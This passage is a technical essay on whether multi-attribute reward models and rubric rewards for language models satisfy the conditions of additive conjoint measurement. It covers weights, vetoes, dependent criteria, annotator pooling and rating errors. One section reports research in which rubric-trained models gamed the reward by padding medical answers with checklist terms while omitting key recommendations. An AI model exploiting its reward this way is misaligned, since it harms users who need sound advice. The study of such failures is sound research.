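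The restriction is easiest to see with verbosity. Many readers presumably prefer a response of medium length. An additive model can represent this by giving level 2 the highest part-worth, but a single weight of −0.4 makes the shortest response the best, other things being equal. A positive weight on complexity likewise favors expert language for every reader. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to produce responses with requested attribute levels, and found that requesting level 2 on both complexity and verbosity gave better responses than requesting level 4 on both. Under the weights from their search, however, level 4 on both scores 0.3 higher. The comparison is not clean, because requesting a different length may also change how helpful or correct the response is, but it gives a reason to doubt that reward is linear in these attributes.

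Part-worths also avoid the relabeling problem of ordinal scores, because changing a level's label doesn't change its part-worth. If people's preferences are additive and their part-worths are unequally spaced, a weighted sum of the original labels will give the wrong differences between responses, and sometimes the wrong order.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed set of weights also assumes the same trade-offs for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered this too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous response, they argue, and much less when a user wants help with a math problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, computes a reward in three steps:

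1. A linear regression on the network's internal state predicts 19 scores for the response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The training data are ratings from eight datasets.
2. Because most of the scores rise with verbosity, the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each, giving rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbose. The developers chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset called UltraFeedback.
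3. A small second network reads the prompt and outputs a weight gᵢ for each score. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

The second step does not affect additivity. Multiplying out the formula gives

R = Σ gᵢrᵢ − (Σ gᵢλᵢ)·r_verbose

so the correction only changes the weight on verbosity. If two scores have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and corrections of 0.5 and 0.2, verbosity ends up with an added weight of −0.41. This number depends on how length and ratings go together in UltraFeedback. It does not tell us how much extra length a reader would accept for a more helpful response.

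The third step preserves additivity within a prompt because the second network does not take the response as input, so the weights are the same for all responses to that prompt. The order of two profiles can reverse from one prompt to another. For example, with weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, a response with safety 5 and helpfulness 2 beats one with safety 3 and helpfulness 4 by 4.4 to 3.2. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the second wins by 3.9 to 2.3. This reversal would violate mutual independence if the prompt were one of the attributes, but annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Each prompt has its own part-worths, with its own zero and unit, so additivity alone does not make rewards comparable across prompts.

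If the second network read the response as well as the prompt, the weights could vary with the scores, and the formula could produce almost any ranking while still looking like a weighted sum. For example, the network could put all the weight on the lowest score, which would turn the sum into the minimum of the scores. Raising correctness from 2 to 3 would then help a response with coherence 3 but not one with coherence 1, so independence would fail.

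Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the weights on people's choices using the Bradley–Terry loss, along with a factor β that multiplies every reward. As with any Bradley–Terry model, any meaning this gives to differences in reward comes from choice frequencies, not from adding up attributes. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model it was built on. The two models differ in both the attribute scores and the prompt-dependent weights, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the weights contributed.

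### Checklists of yes-or-no criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own attributes. A language model wrote a rubric for each question in a set of medical and scientific questions. Each rubric is a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for a good answer. During training, a second language model judged whether a response met each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfall criteria are worded so that a response earns the credit by avoiding the pitfall.

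With yes-or-no criteria, a weighted sum assumes nothing about the shape of the part-worths, because two levels have only one step between them. It still assumes additivity and the sizes of the weights. Under these weights, two important criteria (1.4) or four optional ones (1.2) outweigh one essential criterion (1.0), and an important and an optional criterion together equal it. These trade-offs follow from a choice of round numbers, and nobody derived them from preferences.

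Because each criterion has only two levels, a ranking of checklists would not determine the weights even if a person's preferences were perfectly additive. With three criteria, weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same order as weights of 10, 5 and 1. So the theorem that requires solvability does not apply to checklist rewards, even though they fit additivity most easily.

Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole checklist and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. Training a language model on these ratings gave the best results overall, and they remark that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". No formula describes how such a judge combines the criteria, so whether its ratings have an additive representation is an empirical question, as it is for a person's ratings.

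### A sum that works like a logical "and"

A weighted sum lets a strength in one attribute make up for a weakness in another, which is known as compensation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted a rule under which a response has to be good in every respect. They started with two Bradley–Terry reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For each property they chose a reference response and called a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the judgments on the two properties are independent of each other, the probability that a response is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

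u = Σ ln σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref)

In one example, response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while response B has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The plain sum of rewards rates them equally, because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9 for A, and 9/11 × 99 for B). The log-sigmoid sum favors A, the balanced response, which has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, compared with about 45% for B.

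This rule is still additive, because the term ln σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref) depends on one property only and so serves as the part-worth of that property. The ranking satisfies independence and double cancellation for the same reason that a weighted sum does. Unlike those of a weighted sum, the part-worths rise steeply while a response is worse than the reference, flatten out once it is better, and never exceed zero. Even with a 100% chance of being good on the second property, the unbalanced response would have only a 45% chance of being good on both, so it could not catch up.

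Unrestricted solvability fails because no level of harmlessness offsets this much unhelpfulness. The theorem requires only the restricted form, which still holds if the rewards vary continuously. A reward formula can therefore limit how much one attribute compensates for another and still be additive, and even have an interval scale.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note that separate rewards cannot in general be combined into the probability that a response is good on every property, because that probability may depend on interactions between the properties. They therefore assume that the judgments are statistically independent given the prompt and response, which makes the formula additive. Statistical independence differs from the independence of preferences in the theorem, but here it produces preference independence.

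In their experiments, training on the log-sigmoid sum gave better results than training on the best weighted sum of raw rewards. They counted a response as a win if it beat the original model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by another reward model. Because this measure is itself a logical "and", the result confirms that the rule achieves its aim, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences between helpful and harmless responses follow the rule.

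### The case against full compensation

Several rubric papers from 2026 restrict compensation more strictly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the most direct evidence for doing so. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical prompts with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. They then measured coverage (the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly). Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

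To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by adding medical terms, even if it left out the key recommendation.

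Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is the weighted share of groups that pass. The following table compares several versions, with a language model judging both measures:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
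|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |

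Changing how the reward combined the criteria helped, while shortening the responses or changing the weights did not. Still, no version came close to the untrained model on appropriateness. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the results don't identify one rule as correct.

These results also do not show that physicians' preferences are non-additive. A physician may dislike padding equally in all responses, which an additive representation could capture with a part-worth for padding. The rubrics had no criterion for padding, and reweighting the existing criteria could not supply one. The weighted sum's effect on appropriateness also varied by subject, with falls of 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, and a rise of 16.0 in writing. The experiment does show that a sum can be a poor target for training, because training pushes a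 model towards the criteria that are easiest to satisfy.

The grouped rule is not additive in the criteria. Suppose one group consists of naming the warning signs and saying where to go if they appear, and another, with the same weight, consists of giving the right dose of a fever medicine and saying how often to repeat it. If a response says where to go but not how often to repeat the dose, naming the warning signs is worth more than giving the dose, because only naming the signs completes a group. If the response instead says how often to repeat the dose but not where to go, giving the dose is worth more. Which of the two criteria is worth more therefore depends on whether the other criteria are met, which violates mutual independence.

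If we take the groups as the attributes, the rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum again. As with the gourmet's wine, whether a ranking is additive depends on how we divide up what is being ranked. But there are fewer groups than original attributes, and each group has only two levels, which leaves even less to determine an interval scale.

### Vetoes

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum but added a veto. Their rubrics for questions about images divide criteria into essential and additional. If a response fails an essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its reward is zero. Otherwise it receives the weighted sum. They added the veto because strong performance on additional criteria could otherwise offset an essential failure.

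Suppose an essential criterion has a weight of 1 and an additional criterion has a weight of 0.3. A response that meets both gets 1.3, and one that meets only the essential criterion gets 1. A response that fails the essential criterion gets 0 whether or not it meets the additional one. Meeting the additional criterion therefore raises the reward only when the response also meets the essential one. No part-worths can reproduce this, because the part-worths for meeting and failing the additional criterion would have to be both unequal and equal.

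The veto's violation is milder than that of the people who like long answers when they are correct and short ones when they are wrong, because the veto turns preferences into ties but never reverses them. An additive formula can approximate the veto when the criteria are yes-or-no. If each essential criterion has a weight larger than the sum of all the additional weights, every response that passes ranks above every response that fails, and the passing responses are ranked as they are under the veto. The two rules then differ only in how they order the failing responses.

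Those ties hinder training. Many developers train on rubrics by generating several responses to a prompt and reinforcing the ones that score above average. If all the responses fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when all the criteria formed a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of responses received identical rewards.

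Models trained with the method of Yu and colleagues averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 visual benchmarks than models rewarded only for a correct final answer. Besides the veto, the method added rubrics, a new way of checking answers and a rescaling of scores, so the gain is weak evidence of the veto's effect.

The rescaling creates a different problem for additivity. For each criterion, it stretches the scores of the responses generated together so that small differences between them count for more. Suppose that response P scores 0.9 and 0.6 on two equally weighted additional criteria and Q scores 0.8 on both, all passing scores. If P and Q are the only responses, the rule gives the higher score on each criterion a 1 and the lower score a 0.5, so they tie at 1.5. If a third response scores 0.6 and 0.8, Q rises to 1.83 and wins. If the third response instead scores 0.9 and 0.55, P rises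 to 1.6 and wins. Within one set of responses the rule is still a weighted sum, apart from the veto, but because the order of P and Q depends on the other responses in the set, there is no single ranking of profiles for the theorem to represent.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Some criteria make sense only if a response meets others. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink if the facts are wrong. They also mention a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer, which should apply mainly when the response gives clinical advice. Their method, GEAR, draws a graph of these dependencies for each rubric. If a response does not meet a prerequisite, the criterion that depends on it keeps only a fraction of its value: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition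 that decides whether the criterion applies at all.

Let p be the judge's score from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy and c the score for use of evidence, with accuracy as a strong prerequisite and both weights equal to 1. Before division by the total weight, the reward is

S = p + c(0.2 + 0.8p) = p + 0.2c + 0.8pc

The product pc is an interaction, since evidence is worth 1 when the facts are right and 0.2 when they are wrong. But adding 0.25 to S gives

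S + 0.25 = (p + 0.25)(1 + 0.8c)

and the logarithm of this product is a sum of one term for accuracy and one for evidence. With only these two criteria, the ranking has an additive representation after all. A reader who saw the interaction in the formula and concluded that the preferences behind it were non-additive would be mistaken.

Suppose a third criterion, clear formatting, is worth 0.5 regardless of the other two. Using evidence is worth 1 when the facts are right and 0.2 when they are wrong, so it is worth more than clear formatting only when the facts are right. Each criterion by itself still satisfies independence, since meeting it always helps. But with the third criterion, mutual independence fails, and no rescaling can make the total additive.

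A penalty can make a formula violate even single independence. Suppose a formula adds 1 for clinical advice and subtracts 2 if that advice lacks a disclaimer. Advice with a disclaimer then scores 1, advice without one scores −1, and a response with no advice scores 0. Advice is therefore better than no advice if the response includes a disclaimer, and worse if it doesn't. This preference seems reasonable, but an additive formula would have to get one of the two cases wrong.

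Lv and colleagues trained language models with three versions of the reward and averaged the results over benchmarks in health, writing and law. With Qwen2.5-7B, the plain weighted sum scored 66.4, GEAR scored 72.6, and a strict version that removed all credit for dependent criteria when a prerequisite failed scored 64.0. The pattern was the same with a second language model. The researchers attribute the strict version's weakness to errors by the judge, since one wrong verdict can remove credit that a response deserved. These scores measure how well each reward works for training, so they support partial discounts over both extremes but don't show which rule people's preferences follow.

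### Nominal and effective weights

Every formula so far takes the attribute scores as given. In practice a judge produces them, and the judge may separate good from bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied what this does to a sum. Their judge is a language model, and its score D for a criterion is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "no". They define the reward gain of criterion k as

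Δₖ = (average Dₖ when the response meets the criterion) − (average Dₖ when it does not)

If the formula gives criterion k a weight of wₖ, meeting the criterion raises the total by wₖΔₖ on average. If two criteria have equal weights and gains of 30 and 10, the first therefore counts three times as much as the second. Real gains can vary almost as much. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, the gains in one dataset averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so at equal weights, a criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the average counts about two and a half times as much as one with a gain one standard deviation below it.

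Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of rescaling each criterion's scores so that all the gains equal 1. They did this using the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. After rescaling, the reward ranked 70.26% of the sets of responses entirely correctly by number of criteria met, down from 75.30%. On a second dataset, the share fell from 14.87% to 12.39%.

The reason is that a judge's score differs from its average for responses of the same kind, and dividing by a small gain magnifies this error. If the gains are 30 and 10 and a typical error is 6 on both criteria, rescaling turns the errors into 0.2 and 0.6. Equalizing the gains therefore removes the wrong rankings caused by unequal gains but increases those caused by the judge's errors. Unequal gains can also help when the better response meets the criteria with large gains. The original scores ranked 99.00% of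 such pairs correctly, compared with 86.44% of the pairs in which the gains favored the worse response.

The researchers' own solution leaves the gains unequal and cuts off extreme scores at an upper and a lower limit. This raised the share of fully correct rankings to 77.22% on the first dataset and 16.11% on the second. They compute the limits from each set of responses, so, as with the rescaling of Yu and colleagues, the order of two responses may depend on which other responses are in the set.

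In this experiment, the true ranking is additive by definition, with an equal part-worth for every criterion. Rescaling made the effective weights match those part-worths, but the ranking became less accurate. So the weights that rank responses most accurately can differ from those that describe the preferences, because accurate ranking also requires giving less weight to less reliable scores.

The same may be true of the HelpSteer2 weights, which came from a search for the most accurate weights. Annotators in that dataset agreed more on correctness (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on coherence (0.43). Coherence may have the smaller weight because people care less about it, because its scores are noisier, or both, and the search cannot show which.

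## Whether the attributes of a response fit the theorem

A ranking by weighted sum always satisfies independence and double cancellation. But people judge whole responses, so the theorem can apply to their preferences only if a list of attribute levels can replace each response. That depends on the attributes, on how finely and reliably annotators rate them, and on whose preferences the ranking represents.

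### Attributes that move together

Observing a trade-off between two attributes requires responses that are high on one and low on the other. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The two ratings also have nearly the same average and spread, so a response's correctness score is roughly the best linear prediction of its helpfulness, with a typical error of only 0.4 points. This leaves few responses for testing whether people's preferences satisfy independence, though the correlation doesn't show that they violate it.

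Part of the overlap comes from the definitions. The annotation guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", and when Wang and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs of better and worse responses, they used helpfulness alone to decide which was better. Helpfulness is therefore closer to an overall judgment of the response than to one part of that judgment. If helpfulness is overall quality, a gain in correctness can't make up for a loss of helpfulness, because the helpfulness rating already includes that gain.

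Other attributes also overlap by definition. A coherence score of 0 means that nobody can discern a clear meaning, so a response with that score cannot be fully correct. Correctness includes completeness, which limits how short a fully correct response can be.

The rest of the overlap depends on who wrote the responses. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, reports correlations with helpfulness of 0.85 for correctness and 0.63 for coherence. In HelpSteer2, the correlation is higher for correctness and lower for coherence (0.50). Stronger models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, almost all of which are coherent (the average score is 3.64 out of 4). A developer could commission correct responses that are hard to follow, which strong models seldom produce, but no one can write a correct response that has no discernible meaning.

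### Missing combinations

In the extreme case, correctness and helpfulness always have the same level, so only the profiles (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) exist. Any part-worths that increase from level to level then reproduce the ranking. The preferences are trivially additive, and the part-worths form only an ordinal scale. Double cancellation cannot be tested, because it compares six profiles, including some with unequal levels, such as (2, 1) and (1, 3), which do not exist here.

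Gaps can also hide violations of independence. In an example adapted from Wakker's (1991) *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach*, responses are rated on correctness, coherence, brevity and simplicity. Only four responses exist. Two are both correct and coherent, and two are neither. When both responses are correct and coherent, a person prefers medium brevity and medium simplicity to low brevity and high simplicity. When both are neither, the person faces the same choice and has the opposite preference. This violates independence for brevity and simplicity as a pair. A check that changes one shared level at a time would miss the violation, because it would need responses that are correct but incoherent, or coherent but incorrect, and none exist.

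Wakker also shows that the usual conditions do not always guarantee that part-worths exist when the set of profiles is incomplete. In a second paper, *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets II. The Topological Approach* (1993), Wakker remarks that the literature has underestimated these difficulties. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, however, the theorem for finite sets covers incomplete sets without any trouble. A developer can therefore still test whether part-worths exist for the available profiles, though the theorem does not make them unique.

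One reply is to work only with the combinations that exist. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015), which studies a rule that is not additive overall, constructs additive scales on rectangular blocks of profiles in which every combination occurs, then aligns the scales where the blocks overlap. For example, responses with coherence from 2 to 4 may occur at every level of correctness, while those with coherence 1 occur only with correctness from 0 to 2. The step from correctness 0 to 1 then appears in both blocks and gives their scales a common unit. Each block must still meet the theorem's conditions by itself, including solvability.

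Another reply is to choose different attributes. The simplest change is to drop helpfulness as an attribute and treat it as the outcome that the others explain. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, derived the attributes from data. For each of 550,000 pairs of responses, they subtracted a network's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then found the mutually perpendicular directions in which these differences vary most and used each as a separate score. With a small network, one direction picked the preferred response in 96% of humor comparisons, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model.

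This removes the correlation between scores across the dataset, but a writer may still be unable to change one score without changing the others. The direction that did best on humor also tied for best on user-friendliness, so it is unclear what a reader would be trading away. Luo and colleagues examined the first 100 of the network's 2,048 directions, and most of these have no name that an annotator could use.

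### Responses with the same profile

Dropping helpfulness makes the remaining attributes easier to separate, but the profile may then leave out something that matters. The theorem concerns a ranking of profiles, so any two responses with the same profile must be equally good. In the pop song example, the answer "No" and the full sentence both score 4 on correctness and 4 on coherence, but "No" scores higher on helpfulness. If the profile contained only correctness and coherence, the two would have to count as equally good. Adding complexity and verbosity distinguishes this pair, but the profile still omits some qualities. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a pass-or-fail rating for safety, which is not among the reward model's five outputs. They also give a verbosity score of 4 to any response that is very long for its prompt, whether the length comes from repetition or insightful detail.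 Repetition should lower the coherence score, but no attribute measures insight.

Wang and colleagues used a linear regression to predict helpfulness from the other four attributes in the original HelpSteer data. Together, the four explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. But correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so the other three add almost nothing to the prediction. The unexplained 27% may come from rating errors, a nonlinear relationship or qualities that nobody rated, and we cannot tell which from the regression. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful, but they also call their list of attributes "not exhaustive" and note that creativity and humor can help in story writing but not in classifying text.

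An unrated quality can make preferences appear to violate independence. A reader might compare two coherent responses and prefer the one with correctness 2 to the one with correctness 3 because it is funnier. In a second pair, where both responses are less coherent and neither is funny, the same reader might prefer the one with correctness 3. Going by the ratings, the order of the two correctness levels has changed with coherence, but the reader's preferences may be additive over correctness, coherence and humor.

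Adding humor to the profile would solve this, but each new attribute with five levels multiplies the number of profiles by five. If the reader ranks combinations of correctness and coherence in the same way at every level of humor, a researcher can leave humor out, provided that the responses in each comparison are equally funny. Ratings of unrelated responses don't ensure this. The most direct way to do so is to edit part of a response, leave the rest of its text alone, and compare the two versions.

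### Why five levels are too few

Even with separate attributes and complete profiles, ratings from 0 to 4 do not determine the size of the steps. Consider a person whose preferences follow the HelpSteer2 weights for correctness (0.8) and coherence (0.45), with each step on an attribute worth the same. The two attributes form 25 profiles. Suppose that the person ranks all of them without error, which settles 300 comparisons. The following sets of part-worths for correctness all reproduce the ranking exactly, with the part-worths of coherence held at 0, 0.45, 0.90, 1.35 and 1.80:

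| Correctness level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| First step smaller than the second | 0 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 1.95 | 2.80 |
| First step larger than the second | 0 | 0.85 | 1.40 | 2.25 | 2.80 |

They fit because the comparisons only set upper and lower bounds on each correctness step, measured in coherence steps. A single correctness step is worth more than any one coherence step but less than any two consecutive ones, so it is larger than the largest coherence step but less than twice as large. Two consecutive correctness steps are worth more than three coherence steps but less than four. These bounds allow one correctness step to be almost twice as large as another, and the ranking doesn't show which is larger.

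Only exact ties in the ranking could remove this freedom. Two attributes with five levels each have ten part-worths. Choosing two zeros and a unit fixes three of them. Fixing the other seven would take seven independent ties, and the ranking in this example has none.

Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, proves that certain infinite structures with unique representations are limits of finite ones, so part-worths become more nearly unique as one adds levels. If coherence had 41 levels instead of five, with equal steps of 0.045, each correctness step would be between 17 and 18 coherence steps in size, so no correctness step could exceed another by more than about 6%.

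Annotators could hardly distinguish 41 levels of coherence, but not every attribute needs such fine levels. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that under suitable conditions, two solvable attributes are enough. One constructs part-worths for the two fine attributes while holding the coarse ones fixed, then brings the coarse ones back one at a time. A researcher could use word count and the share of true claims as the fine attributes and leave coherence at five levels.

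The decimals that reward models output, such as 2.7, are predictions of ratings, and nobody has shown that people can tell a 2.7 from a 2.8. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested how well a simple classifier could recover attribute levels from the internal states of reward models. They merged the five levels of the original HelpSteer ratings into two or three, partly because the responses are unevenly spread, with 8% at helpfulness 0 and 42% at 4. For one reward model, the classifier identified the correctness level in 72.6% of cases with two levels and 51.5% with three. Some decline is expected because guessing is harder with three levels, and accuracy on helpfulness hardly changed. Still, if three levels of correctness are hard to recover, there is little reason to trust the decimals as finer levels.

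A developer may also settle for an approximate scale. In the example, every set of part-worths that fits the ranking makes the gap from correctness 0 to 2 larger than the gap from 2 to 3, so the ranking supports that comparison even though it doesn't determine the size of either gap. It doesn't support the claim that the gaps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are equal. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe how to explore all the part-worths that fit using linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. A developer could use this method to find which claims about gaps hold for every set of part-worths that fits.

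### One order from many annotators

The theorem assumes a single preference order, but about 1,000 people rated the HelpSteer2 responses. Pooled preferences can fail to be additive even when each person's preferences are additive. In the table below, three annotators compare responses by correctness and brevity, in that order, with levels from 1 to 3. The steps are the gains in part-worth from level 1 to 2 and from level 2 to 3.

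| | Correctness steps | Brevity steps | Prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2) | Prefers (3, 2) to (2, 3) | Prefers (3, 1) to (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator B | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator C | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | | | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator satisfies double cancellation, but the majority violates it. Two of the three annotators favor the more correct response in the first comparison, and two do so in the second, but only Annotator A favors it in both. Double cancellation requires the majority to favor the more correct response in the third comparison too, but the majority favors the briefer one.

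Majority voting, by contrast, preserves independence. If no annotator's choice depends on the attribute levels that two responses share, changing those levels changes no votes, so the result stays the same. A pooled dataset can therefore pass every test of independence and still fail double cancellation. But pooling is guaranteed to preserve independence only if the same people judge every comparison. Wang and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 annotators rarely rated the same samples as one another. If people who like long answers judge the correct responses, and people who like short answers judge the incorrect ones, their pooled choices will violate independence even though no individual's choices do.

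Averaging part-worths, unlike counting votes, preserves additivity, because an average of sums is a sum of averages. In the example, every averaged step is 5/3, so all three comparisons end in ties. But each annotator's part-worths have their own unit. If we double all of Annotator A's part-worths, they represent A's preferences equally well, yet the averaged correctness steps rise to 7/3 and the averaged brevity steps only to 2. The more correct response then wins all three comparisons, and the annotators' rankings don't determine which average is right.

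The best remedy is to collect enough comparisons from each person to test each person separately. Reward models fitted to individuals are a step toward this, but they do not necessarily recover anyone's trade-offs. Luo and colleagues adapt their reward model to a new user with a small set of that user's choices, weighting each direction according to how well it predicts those choices by itself. Such a weight does not measure how much of one quality the user would give up for another.

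Researchers can also remove disagreement from the data. For HelpSteer2, up to five people rated each response, and Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most. They also discarded about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Altogether, they removed about half of all annotations. They acknowledge that some disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than misunderstanding. The filtered ratings may therefore look more like one person's judgments than the full set would.

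### Unreliable ratings

Finally, a test of additivity needs to know which level each response has. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
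| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The improvements included clearer instructions for difficult cases, but some of the increase came from discarding annotations that disagreed. The low figure for coherence is also partly due to its narrow range of scores. When most responses score near 4, small errors are large compared with the real differences between responses.

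A single wrong rating can create a false violation of double cancellation. Suppose a person has the part-worths from the repaired table, 0, 5 and 8 for correctness and 0, 4 and 6 for brevity. This person prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2) and (3, 2) to (2, 3). Double cancellation then requires them to prefer (3, 1) to (1, 3), and they do, by 8 to 6. But if an annotator has given a correctness score of 3 to a response that deserves 2, the response labeled (3, 1) is worth only 5 and loses to (1, 3), so the person seems to violate double cancellation. If each of the three comparisons uses two new responses, the test depends on 12 ratings, two for each response. If each rating has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 12 are right only 28% of the time.

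Errors can also conceal real violations. People who always prefer long answers when they are correct and short ones when they are wrong violate independence as sharply as possible. If 30% of the labels "correct" and "wrong" are mistaken, they will seem to prefer the long answer in 70% of the pairs labeled correct and 30% of those labeled wrong. At an error rate of 50%, the difference would disappear. Errors may also be correlated across attributes, since the same annotator rates all five. A good overall impression could raise every score and make the attributes look more closely connected than they are.

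More annotators per response would reduce random errors, though not a shared tendency of this kind, and their cost is a serious obstacle. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of many multi-attribute reward models to a shortage of good ratings, because human ratings are hard to collect at scale and those from language models are often poor. Length can be measured without ratings by counting words, and a researcher can control part of a response's correctness by planting a known number of false claims in it.

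With ordinary ratings, some violations are inevitable even if everyone's preferences are additive. A useful test therefore compares the number of violations with the number that rating errors alone would produce. Agreement between annotators is not enough to estimate those errors, because annotators also disagree when their tastes differ. Having the same annotators rate the same responses twice would help separate errors from differences in taste.

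## What an additively derived scale measures

Suppose one person ranks the responses, the attributes have fine levels, nobody misjudges a level, and the preferences satisfy every condition of the theorem. The part-worths then form an interval scale, but we still need to know what a gap between two of them means for the person who ranked the responses.

### Equal gaps as equal compensation

In the interviewer's example, responses with 60%, 70% and 78% of their claims true have part-worths of 0, 1 and 2 for correctness. The steps from 60% to 70% and from 70% to 78% are equal because the person would accept a response of 400 words instead of 300 in exchange for either improvement.

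*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) cites a textbook definition that uses this relation. The midvalue of a range is the level at which a person would give up as much of another attribute to move from the bottom to the midvalue as to move from the midvalue to the top. By this definition, 70% is the midvalue of the range from 60% to 78%. Gaps between whole responses work the same way. The gap from a total of 1 to a total of 3 is twice the gap from 3 to 4 because it consists of two steps, each of which would offset the same change in length as the step from 3 to 4.

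If preferences are additive, two steps in correctness that each offset the same loss of brevity must also each offset the same loss of coherence, or of any other attribute. A real person's preferences could violate this, so calling the steps equal claims more than that the person gave certain answers about word counts.

The totals still have an arbitrary zero, so a response with a total of 4 is not twice as good as one with a total of 2. Adding the totals of two responses doesn't give their combined quality either, just as two systems at 2°C don't have a combined temperature of 4°C (an example from Nebel's *The Sum of Well-Being*).

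The scale also doesn't measure how pleased the person would be with a response, what risks they would take to get it, or how reliably they would choose it. The interviewer didn't ask about any of these, and inferring each one from the scale requires a further premise.

### Sums or products

One objection is that even the equality of the steps depends on the researcher's choice to add part-worths rather than multiply factors. As Bouyssou and Pirlot observed, taking the exponentials of the totals keeps the ranking of the responses and turns the sum into a product. Part-worths of 0, 1 and 2 then become factors of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, with unequal steps of 1.72 and 4.67.

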